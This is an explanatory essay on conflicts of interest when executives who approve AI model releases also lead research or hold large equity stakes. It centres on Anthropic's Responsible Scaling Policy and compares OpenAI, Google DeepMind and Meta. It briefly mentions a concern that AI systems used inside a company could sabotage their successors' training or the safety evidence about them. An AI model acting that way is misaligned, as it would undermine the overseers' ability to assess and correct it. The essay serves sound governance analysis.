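# Conflicts of interest when AI safety executives also lead research or hold equity

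## What a safety sign-off is and what counts as a conflict of interest

Some companies that build advanced AI let a senior executive approve new models as safe to release when that executive also helps direct the research that produces them and owns shares that gain value if they sell. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, publishes more than most about how it makes this decision. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), make the final decision. The company's October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as RSO. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer.

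Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers have long had rules for people who must judge a matter in which they have a stake. They call this situation a conflict of interest. The term describes a person's position, so someone can have a serious conflict and still decide honestly and well.

### What the decision is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 law on such companies, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

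A safety sign-off is the formal decision that a model's risks are acceptable and the next step may go ahead, whether that is further training, use inside the company, or release to the public. Internal use needs approval because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Anthropic's concern is that AI systems used widely inside an AI company could interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The safety executive is whoever holds or shares the authority to give or refuse the sign-off.

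Signing off on a model means judging its risks "acceptable", which is a looser word than "safe". In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. A sign-off therefore combines an estimate of how likely serious harm is with a value judgment about how much risk the benefits are worth. Two competent people could agree on the estimate and still reach different decisions.

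Outsiders have trouble checking the result, partly because the company holds the evidence. The public versions of the reports leave things out, sometimes for good reason, since details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from the public version of its first Risk Report under the current policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (March 2026), welcomed the new reports but pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which it called "grading its own homework". The policy required outside review only when a model crossed a very high threshold of capability and the redactions hid something important. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, the power to ask for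 a review at other times.

Full access would not settle the matter either. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have triggered further duties. But Anthropic (2026) added that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. The rewritten policy it published later that month calls for strong arguments instead of the fixed tiers of safeguards in earlier versions. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what a good risk assessment looks like. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy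 v3*, that "the central principle is trust".

Experience also corrects mistakes slowly, because the harms in question are rare and extreme. An uneventful release is weak evidence that the decision to approve it was sound. If a model had a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, its release would pass without incident 49 times in 50, and the people who approved it would look right.

### When an interest becomes a conflict

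The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article about doctors and medical researchers by the political theorist Dennis Thompson in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Thompson defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same definition in 2009. Its version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence rather than a tendency toward it.

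The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. For a safety executive, it is judging correctly whether a model's risks are acceptable. Secondary interests are other things a person may want from the same decision. Money is the obvious one, but the committee also lists professional advancement, recognition, and favors to friends, students and colleagues. Most of these are respectable aims, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in the decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though Thompson (2009) states in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that it is no more corrupting than other secondary interests.

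The conflict is the combination of circumstances, and it exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. For Thompson, saying that someone has a conflict describes a kind of situation and the risk that experience has taught us to expect from it, so the common reply that they would never let money influence them misses the point. Policies avoid inquiring into motives for practical reasons too, since an inquiry would be intrusive and would seldom reach a reliable answer, and decision-makers do not always know their own motives.

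Thompson answers a better reply, "judge my decision, not my finances", by arguing that most people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, and that the experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The committee adds that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, so whether others accept the outcome may depend on whether they can trust the person who decided. These points also apply to a safety sign-off, where some of the evidence is secret and feedback is slow.

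The same reasoning protects the executive. When a stake does distort a decision, Thompson treats that as a separate and more serious offense that needs its own proof, which a shareholding does not provide. Marcia Angell, a former editor in chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, titled an article *We don't know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers*, but added that "we certainly know they might" (Angell, 2016). Good conduct does not remove a conflict either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence of how the company's leaders acted on one occasion, but it did not change their circumstances.

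Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson and the committee measure by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm it could do, using three criteria for each. The table below includes their medical examples, and its right-hand column applies the criteria to a safety executive who is also a founder and research leader.

| Criterion | Example from medicine | Counterpart in a safety sign-off |
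| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the secondary interest | Shares in a small biotechnology firm awaiting a trial result | Founder's shares in a company that lives by its models |
| Length and depth of the relationship | A continuing board seat, as against a one-time grant | Years spent building the company |
| Discretion | A principal investigator, as against a lab technician | A final say where few fixed tests apply |
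| Value of the primary interest | Patients' welfare, sound research | Protection of the public from catastrophe |
| Scope of the consequences | Practice guidelines that affect millions of patients | Everyone whom the model's use or misuse could reach |
| Accountability | Review by independent colleagues | Review by a board, trustees or outside experts |

Such an executive's conflict is about as severe as possible on the first five rows. On the sixth, its severity depends on the company and on whether the company's reviewers are effective, independent and free of conflicts, as the committee requires.

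### Money and roles

A safety executive has a financial conflict when their decisions affect their own wealth. Suppose a frontier developer hires a safety executive from the nuclear industry who has never trained a model and has no friends on the research team, but takes most of their pay in company shares. Refusing to release a model would lower the value of that pay. The sums can be very large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made a 0.1% stake worth $1.5 billion.

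A role conflict comes from holding two jobs with different goals. Suppose the head of research at a nonprofit laboratory draws a fixed salary and owns no shares. This person chose the training method, defended it against doubters and promised the staff a spring launch, and must now decide whether the finished model is too dangerous to use. They will earn the same either way, but refusing would mean telling the team, and perhaps admitting to themselves, that a year's work went wrong.

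A co-founder who leads research, owns a large stake and gives the sign-off has both a research conflict and a financial one, and removing either leaves the other in place. If they sold every share, for example, they would still be leading the research.

A safety executive who also leads research has a conflict of interest during a sign-off, though this may not be obvious, because a research leader's duty to build capable models is also genuine. A company could say that the executive simply has two duties, which would make this what the National Academies committee calls a conflict of obligation. In such a conflict, which the committee distinguishes from a conflict of interest, two duties collide and neither has a prior claim. Its example is a doctor who must either keep an infected patient's secret or protect someone the patient could infect. A sign-off is different because its purpose gives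 the safety judgment priority. During that decision, success in research is a secondary interest, however honorable it is at other times.

A conflict of interest can be hard to separate from legitimate judgment because a safety sign-off also weighs a model's benefits. An executive may properly argue that a model will help cure diseases, or that its revenue will pay for safety research. Expected sales can therefore enter the decision twice, as a public benefit and as a private gain. An observer who hears only the argument from public benefit cannot tell how much the private gain influenced the decision, and the executive may not be able to tell either.

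Anthropic's policy sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers. An organization that reviews a Risk Report may not hold a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their superiors may not hold one either, and they may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The policy does not apply these rules to the chief executive or the RSO. Doing so would be hard without changing how the company pays its leaders, and some people think those two officials should have a great deal at stake.

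### Two positions

Defenders of the arrangement argue that a safety officer needs rank and technical knowledge to block a release. Withholding a finished model means losing sales, disappointing the people who made it and possibly giving a competitor the lead. An outsider with a safety title and little rank will hear about problems late, will depend on the researchers to explain them, and can be fired for objecting too often. The company will overrule such an officer, or the officer will learn which objections not to raise. A co-founder knows how the team trained the model and where the tests are weak, talks to the chief executive as an equal and is hard to dismiss. On this view, an officer without conflicts of interest protects nobody if they cannot stop a release. This view has some support in medicine. Thompson accepts that it may be necessary to let the scientist who discovered and patented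 a treatment help design its trial, because nobody else could make the results scientifically valid. The National Academies committee allows similar exceptions if they are rare and safeguards first reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Critics argue that a safety sign-off leaves much to judgment. No test settles whether a risk is acceptable, so someone has to decide which warning signs deserve another month of work, how far to trust a reassuring result and when to stop looking. A person who gains from release can settle each of these points in favor of release, in good faith and with a respectable reason every time. Seniority makes this worse because nobody below is well placed to correct the error. After Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that its safeguards no longer depended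 on tests specified in advance but on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Amodei (2026) accepts part of the critics' premise for companies, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. Critics would add that a signer who holds shares has those incentives personally.

The two camps disagree most sharply about discretion. In Thompson's framework, wide discretion makes a conflict more severe, but defenders of the senior insider consider it the whole reason to choose one. Both views can be right, in which case promoting an executive makes them more able to stop a release but less likely to want to.

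Which effect is larger is an empirical question. It depends on how much, if at all, an interest of this kind changes the judgments of people who are trying to be honest. It also depends on whether senior safety executives have stopped or delayed models that junior ones would have had to let through. Even if both effects are strong, the dilemma holds only if the authority and knowledge can't be separated from the conflict. A company might be able to give someone a founder's authority and a researcher's knowledge without the shares, or without responsibility for the model under review. If it can, there is little reason to accept the conflict. If the authority really does come from having built and owned the company, then any gain in independence reduces power, and the choice is how much of one to give up for the other.

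## How release decisions are approved and who approves them

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policies differ in who makes the final decision and in how much information they include about that person. Anthropic describes its steps in enough detail to follow a decision from first draft to approval, so it is a good example.

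Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Anthropic describes it as a voluntary framework, which means the company wrote the rules for its own approvals and can rewrite them.

### From draft to decision at Anthropic

The process centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports because they might sabotage important work or automate AI research. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. The report explains how these models could contribute to a catastrophe, what tests show about their abilities and behavior, which safeguards are in place and how much risk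 remains.

Anthropic lists these steps for approving a report:

1. The company's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments as well.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that depend on it.
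4. The chief executive and the RSO promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the staff's comments.

Everyone who must act before the decision works for Anthropic and ultimately answers to the chief executive. However, the staff's criticisms reach the directors and trustees, so an expert who thinks the report is too optimistic can expect people outside management to read the objection. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so many colleagues could notice if the two executives ignored a serious warning.

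The policy assigns release decisions to both the chief executive and the RSO but has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would let the RSO stop a release that the chief executive wants. This fits the RSO's separate duty to approve development and deployment decisions. But the policy also has no rule on who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, the veto is weaker than it appears, and its strength depends on the standing of whoever holds the post.

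Approval by the chief executive and the RSO isn't enough when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report too. In such an analysis, Anthropic might concede a serious risk that a new model could give an attacker real help in making a biological weapon, but argue that rival models already offer the same help and that one more adds little. The two executives can themselves accept a claim about absolute risk, such as that Anthropic's safeguards make such help very unlikely to get through.

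Anthropic must also disclose more when it relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument, which compares it with rivals, and believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk. Its report must then include what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and how that knowledge affected its assessment. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

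How often the board and the Trust get a vote therefore depends on what counts as a "major role". The policy doesn't specify who decides that, but presumably the chief executive and the RSO do, because they receive the report first. Directors and trustees could read it afterwards and object that their approval was necessary. The executives still have some reason to argue that absolute risk is low, because they can approve that argument without asking anyone else.

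### Releases between reports

New models often arrive between Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, so employees may use the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

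The next Risk Report must revisit decisions to use such models internally if no earlier report covered them. It has to describe how the company made each decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given anything learned since. This review is useful, but the chief executive and the RSO also approve this report, so they sign off on the company's assessment of their own earlier judgments.

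The four approval steps apply to Risk Reports. The policy lists no equivalent steps for the analysis of a single model, so it requires neither staff criticism nor notice to the board. The RSO still has a general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic may well do more in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before a model's internal deployment and includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

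A Risk Report can't block a release by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the 2026 rewrite, sees this as an advantage because people can write more honestly and completely when an unwelcome finding doesn't automatically stop a launch. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz grants that this makes sense, since the report still informs the release decision. But he adds that it then matters whether one trusts the other mechanisms that rely on the report. The main one is the judgment of the two executives.

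Outside reviewers may also comment too late to affect a decision. In a full external review, Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have normally approved the release. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future, and giving reviewers closer access may bring some of the same benefit. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

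### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

The RSO is responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic lists six duties, and notes that there may be others:

- propose updates to the policy when needed;
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models;
- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
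- receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
- make judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

Someone with no other job could do all these duties as a kind of senior compliance officer. The duties are harder to keep separate from other interests when the RSO also runs part of the business. Checking a contract might mean objecting to a deal that would fund the RSO's own research. Making sure safety work has enough people and computing power might mean taking them from a team the RSO leads.

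The powers to interpret the policy and to propose changes to it get too little attention. When a rule is unclear, the RSO can decide what it means and then approve a model under that reading. The RSO and the chief executive, who both approve releases, can later propose new wording that makes the reading permanent. The board must approve any change, in consultation with the Trust, so the executives can't rewrite the policy alone, but the directors start from the wording the executives propose.

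Anthropic's policy calls a model "highly capable" if it could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top AI researchers. Compulsory outside review depends on this threshold, so its wording affects how much independent scrutiny the company must accept.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast, a harder threshold to reach because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

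In the July version, Anthropic also decided that a company would not cross the threshold if AI tools kept progress steady only by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would be far slower without them. Anthropic again chose the reading under which a company would cross later.

Anthropic has a reasonable explanation. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress, and a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown may never lead to that. Not all the changes made the threshold harder to cross. The July text adds a second route that version 3.0 did not spell out, under which a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Nothing in this history is evidence of bad faith, but the officials who propose where to set the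 threshold are also the ones whose reports would face compulsory review. That makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a clarification is correct or just suits those officials.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (effective May 2025) gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer narrower questions to decide. It defined capability thresholds in advance and set required safeguards for each. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The executives first decided whether the company had shown that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it had not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it, and the executives then decided whether the required safeguards were in place.

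| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSO's purpose | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the policy is well designed and implemented | Implementing the policy |
| What the CEO and the RSO decide | Whether a model is clear of set thresholds or has the safeguards that they require | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what development or deployment may follow |
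| Staff comments | Generally to improve later assessments, but likely before a high-stakes decision | Before the executives approve a Risk Report |
| Notice to the board and the Trust | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after approval |
| Argument that rivals pose the risk anyway | A possible reason to lower the required safeguards, listed under policy changes, which need the board's approval and consultation with the Trust | Needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust if it plays a major role |
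| Telling the board about serious breaches | A duty of the RSO | A duty of the company |
| Unclear wording | The RSO's or CEO's judgment, with a promise to try to clarify the text in the next update | The RSO's judgment |

The new description of the RSO's purpose is narrower. An officer responsible for implementing a policy could conclude that the job is done once the company has followed the procedure, while one responsible for reducing catastrophic risk has clear grounds to oppose a release that follows every rule but still looks dangerous. But the practical difference may be small, because the older wording already tied the officer's purpose mainly to the policy, and implementing the newer policy requires judging a model's overall risk.

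The timing of the notice to the board matters more. Version 2.2 required the executives to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". They did not need anyone's agreement, and because the policy set no minimum interval, they could have complied by sending a message on the morning of a launch. Still, directors and trustees were sure to learn of the decision while there was time to question it. Under the 2026 text, they learn of it after the approval. If the launch comes weeks later, they may have as much time as before, but the policy no longer guarantees them any.

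Both versions of the procedure require notice to the board only when the executives approve something, not when they decide to hold a model back. This favors safety because it directs the board's attention to the decisions that could cause harm.

The rewrite also removed some powers the RSO could use alone. Under version 2.2, the officer could order a full assessment of a model even when the routine criteria didn't call for one. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. Both powers let the RSO be more cautious than the rules required without first persuading the chief executive. Version 3.4 has no equivalent to either, but it lets any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decide that a report's redactions are significant, which can trigger an outside review.

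The largest change is in what the executives may approve. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that it had the required safeguards, although the executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. The 2026 policy dropped the unconditional commitment to pause and instead calls for the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its remaining risks. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The change leaves the two executives with a broader question to decide and fewer fixed criteria that others could use to check their decision.

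The 2026 changes gave executives more discretion overall, but some strengthened oversight. Staff criticism now has to reach the executives before they approve a Risk Report, whereas in 2025 it often served only to improve the next assessment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to regular briefings and a say over who conducts external reviews, in addition to its power to request them. These give the trustees more ways to find out how executives use their discretion. A change in July weakened oversight by reducing how widely full, unredacted reports must be shared. They used to go to all staff with regular clearance, but now have to reach only 200 or more. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

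### The people in the posts

Anthropic's policy describes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as "a designated member of staff". It does not name the holder or set any requirements about rank, research duties or equity. Anthropic has chosen to give the role to co-founders with senior technical jobs, first Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan.

Both men had also worked for years with the other signatory, Dario Amodei. In 2020, before Anthropic existed, Kaplan and McCandlish led the work on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Amodei co-authored. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power, and it became one of the main scientific reasons for building ever larger models. Kaplan and McCandlish are therefore among the people best qualified to judge what a new model might be able to do.

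Two signatures are good protection against one person's carelessness or a mistake that a well-informed colleague would notice, but they protect less well against an assumption or interest that both people share. Amodei and Kaplan helped found the same company, own shares in it and have spent years on the same line of research. If those circumstances affect one's judgment, they could affect the other's in the same direction.

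The executives can still refuse approval. Anthropic's April 2026 update made clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Eadicicco reports a pause in general releases that came from the chief executive, one of the two people with authority to approve them. Such a pause does not by itself stop training or internal use, which still need approval. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. For most decisions under its policy, Anthropic relies on its executives being willing to hold a model back.

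### How other companies decide

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group's participation. Because the group only advises, it has less formal power than Anthropic's RSO, who approves decisions.

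OpenAI's board has a more explicit role than Anthropic's and can reverse a decision by the leadership. In September 2024 the company announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, would oversee major launches with the full board, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that was still true when he approved a model, he would have had no financial conflict from owning shares, but he would still have had a role conflict because he was also responsible for the company's products and growth.

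Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 uses tests to warn when a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. When a Google model triggers a warning, the company prepares a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework gives DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but doesn't specify which of them must approve a given plan.

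Shane Legg could approve some plans and only advise on others. He is a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Legg also leads the AGI Safety Council. In April 2025 DeepMind said the council analyzes risks and recommends safety measures, which sounds advisory, but the framework lists it among the bodies that might approve a plan. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who headed the company's work on responsibility, led the separate Responsibility and Safety Council. Spreading a decision across several councils can dilute the influence of any one member's interests, but it also makes it harder to know whose interests to examine.

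Meta discloses less about who approves releases. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, internal and external experts contribute to the assessment of a model's risk, and senior decision-makers receive the results. The framework does not name these decision-makers, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether they also run model development. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him if they disagree with a release decision, whoever approves it.

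These three descriptions are based on documents and statements from 2023 to 2025. The dates in the table matter because companies often revise such arrangements.

| Company | Who decides | What else that person runs | Known equity | Who can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | The CEO, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, a post that Jared Kaplan took in October 2024 | Amodei runs the company; Kaplan was chief science officer when appointed | Both hold founders' shares | The board, through its general authority over executives; the board and the Trust must both approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risk |
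| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | The CEO, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Altman runs the company | None, by Altman's statement in May 2023 | The board, which can reverse a decision; with its safety committee, it can also delay a release |
| Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) | One or more review councils, depending on the case | Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, is chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, who co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, was chief operating officer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
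| Meta (framework of February 2025) | Senior decision-makers, not named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the approvers | Not disclosed; Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes |

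## What a large shareholding does to the decision

Both people who approve Anthropic's models hold founders' shares, which have had a public price since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. That price makes it possible to compare what an approver could gain from a release with what everyone else could lose.

### What the executives own

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the founders' holdings from the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October, before its initial public offering. Each of the seven had about 240 million shares at the end of September. Jared Kaplan had 242.4 million and Dario Amodei 240.6 million. At the November offering price of $83, 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion, and each 1% move in the price changed their value by about $199 million.

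Those counts include 2,185,400 stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and 639,500 restricted stock units, which turn into shares on a schedule. Together they make up 1.2% of a founder's total. An option gains value when the share price rises, but its holder can decline to buy if the price falls, so options reward risk-taking more than shares do. Almost all of the founders' holdings are shares, so they lose as much from a fall in the price as they gain from an equal rise.

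Anthropic's founders would keep nearly all of their wealth if they resigned. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company gave Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, its president, about 2.9 million more stock units each. The other founders apparently received the same. The units pay out over several years, and only while the holder stays. At $83 per unit, each grant is worth about $244 million, little more than 1% of a founder's existing stake, so the threat of losing it gives a founder little reason to stay quiet in a dispute about safety.

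The founders can't yet sell most of what they own. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, covers the rest. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, says it lasts up to 365 days from November 18, or less if the company has published its third-quarter 2027 results. Some of the shares come free after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. Until then, a founder can't profit from a brief jump in the share price, which weakens any motive to rush out a model for a quick gain. A founder would also still own the shares if a model released this winter caused an accident in the spring.

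Anthropic's share price fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*) and had reached $119.68 by December 3 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). The value of a stake of 240 million shares therefore rose from $18.1 billion to $28.7 billion in nine days.

Many of the staff who write and criticize the risk assessments have a financial conflict too. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these were worth close to $250 billion, at a company with about 5,300 employees. The article also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10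 million each. Staff criticism can still catch a careless argument or a missing test, but most of the critics would also profit from a successful release.

OpenAI is a private company, but two of its founders' stakes became public in court after Elon Musk sued it, accusing its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. AP (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. That stake is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates approves releases, and the testimony does not establish that Brockman has that role.

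Ilya Sutskever's position at OpenAI was closer to the arrangement at Anthropic, since he was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion six months later, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had left in 2024 and started a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but his financial interest in OpenAI's success was still growing in 2026.

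Sutskever's conduct in November 2023 is hard to explain by money alone. He helped the board dismiss Altman, which put the company's future in doubt, then regretted it and voted to bring him back. He testified that Altman was dismissed for a pattern of dishonesty. Although neither vote was a safety sign-off, the vote to dismiss Altman shows that owning part of a company does not always stop a senior researcher from doing something that could sharply reduce its value.

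### A hypothetical release

The numbers in this example are invented, except that the stake is about the size of an Anthropic founder's. A safety executive owns 1.8% of a frontier developer worth $1.1 trillion, which comes to $20 billion. (Lichtenberg puts each Anthropic founder's share at 1.4%, but he counts shares that the company may have to issue later. As a fraction of the shares that exist now, it is about 1.8%.)

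Releasing a new model would add $20 billion to the company's value, including $360 million for the executive. The release also carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would do other people $30 trillion of harm, roughly a year's output of the US economy. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per release over many such gambles, is $30 billion.

The executive would also lose money in the catastrophe, but shareholders can't lose more on their shares than the shares are worth. If the company collapsed, wiping out $20 billion, an executive with 0.1% of the shares would lose $20 million.

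| | Gain from release | Expected loss from catastrophe | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The executive | $360 million | $20 million | $340 million gain |
| All shareholders, including the executive | $20 billion | $1.1 billion | $18.9 billion gain |
| Everyone else | None, by assumption | $30 billion | $30 billion loss |
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $31.1 billion | $11.1 billion loss |

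On these figures the release is a bad decision that makes the executive $340 million richer on average.

If a release adds *G* to the value of the company, an executive who owns a fraction *s* of it gains *sG*. If the release also has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company, currently worth *V*, the executive expects to lose *psV*. The executive therefore profits on average as long as *p* is below *G*/*V*, which here is $20 billion divided by $1.1 trillion, or 1.8%. (This matches the executive's ownership share only because of the numbers chosen.) For society, the limit is about *G* divided by the total harm, which is $20 billion divided by $30 trillion, or 0.07%. If the true risk is between about 0.07% and 1.8%, the release is bad for society but profitable for the executive.

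The size of the stake, *s*, cancels out of the calculation, so an employee who owns 0.01% of the company has the same break-even level of risk as a founder who owns 1.8%. Reducing a stake shrinks the financial incentive to release, but the incentive still favors release up to that same level of risk.

The two limits differ because the possible harm is 27 times what the whole company is worth. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that anyone who could never pay for all the damage they might do has too little reason to prevent it. Insurance can sometimes help, because insurers charge more for dangerous activities or insist on precautions. But Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

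Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it a wider legal duty than an ordinary company. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors therefore have clear legal grounds to turn down a profitable release that endangers the public. But the founders still gain or lose money on their own shares when the price moves.

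### What the example leaves out

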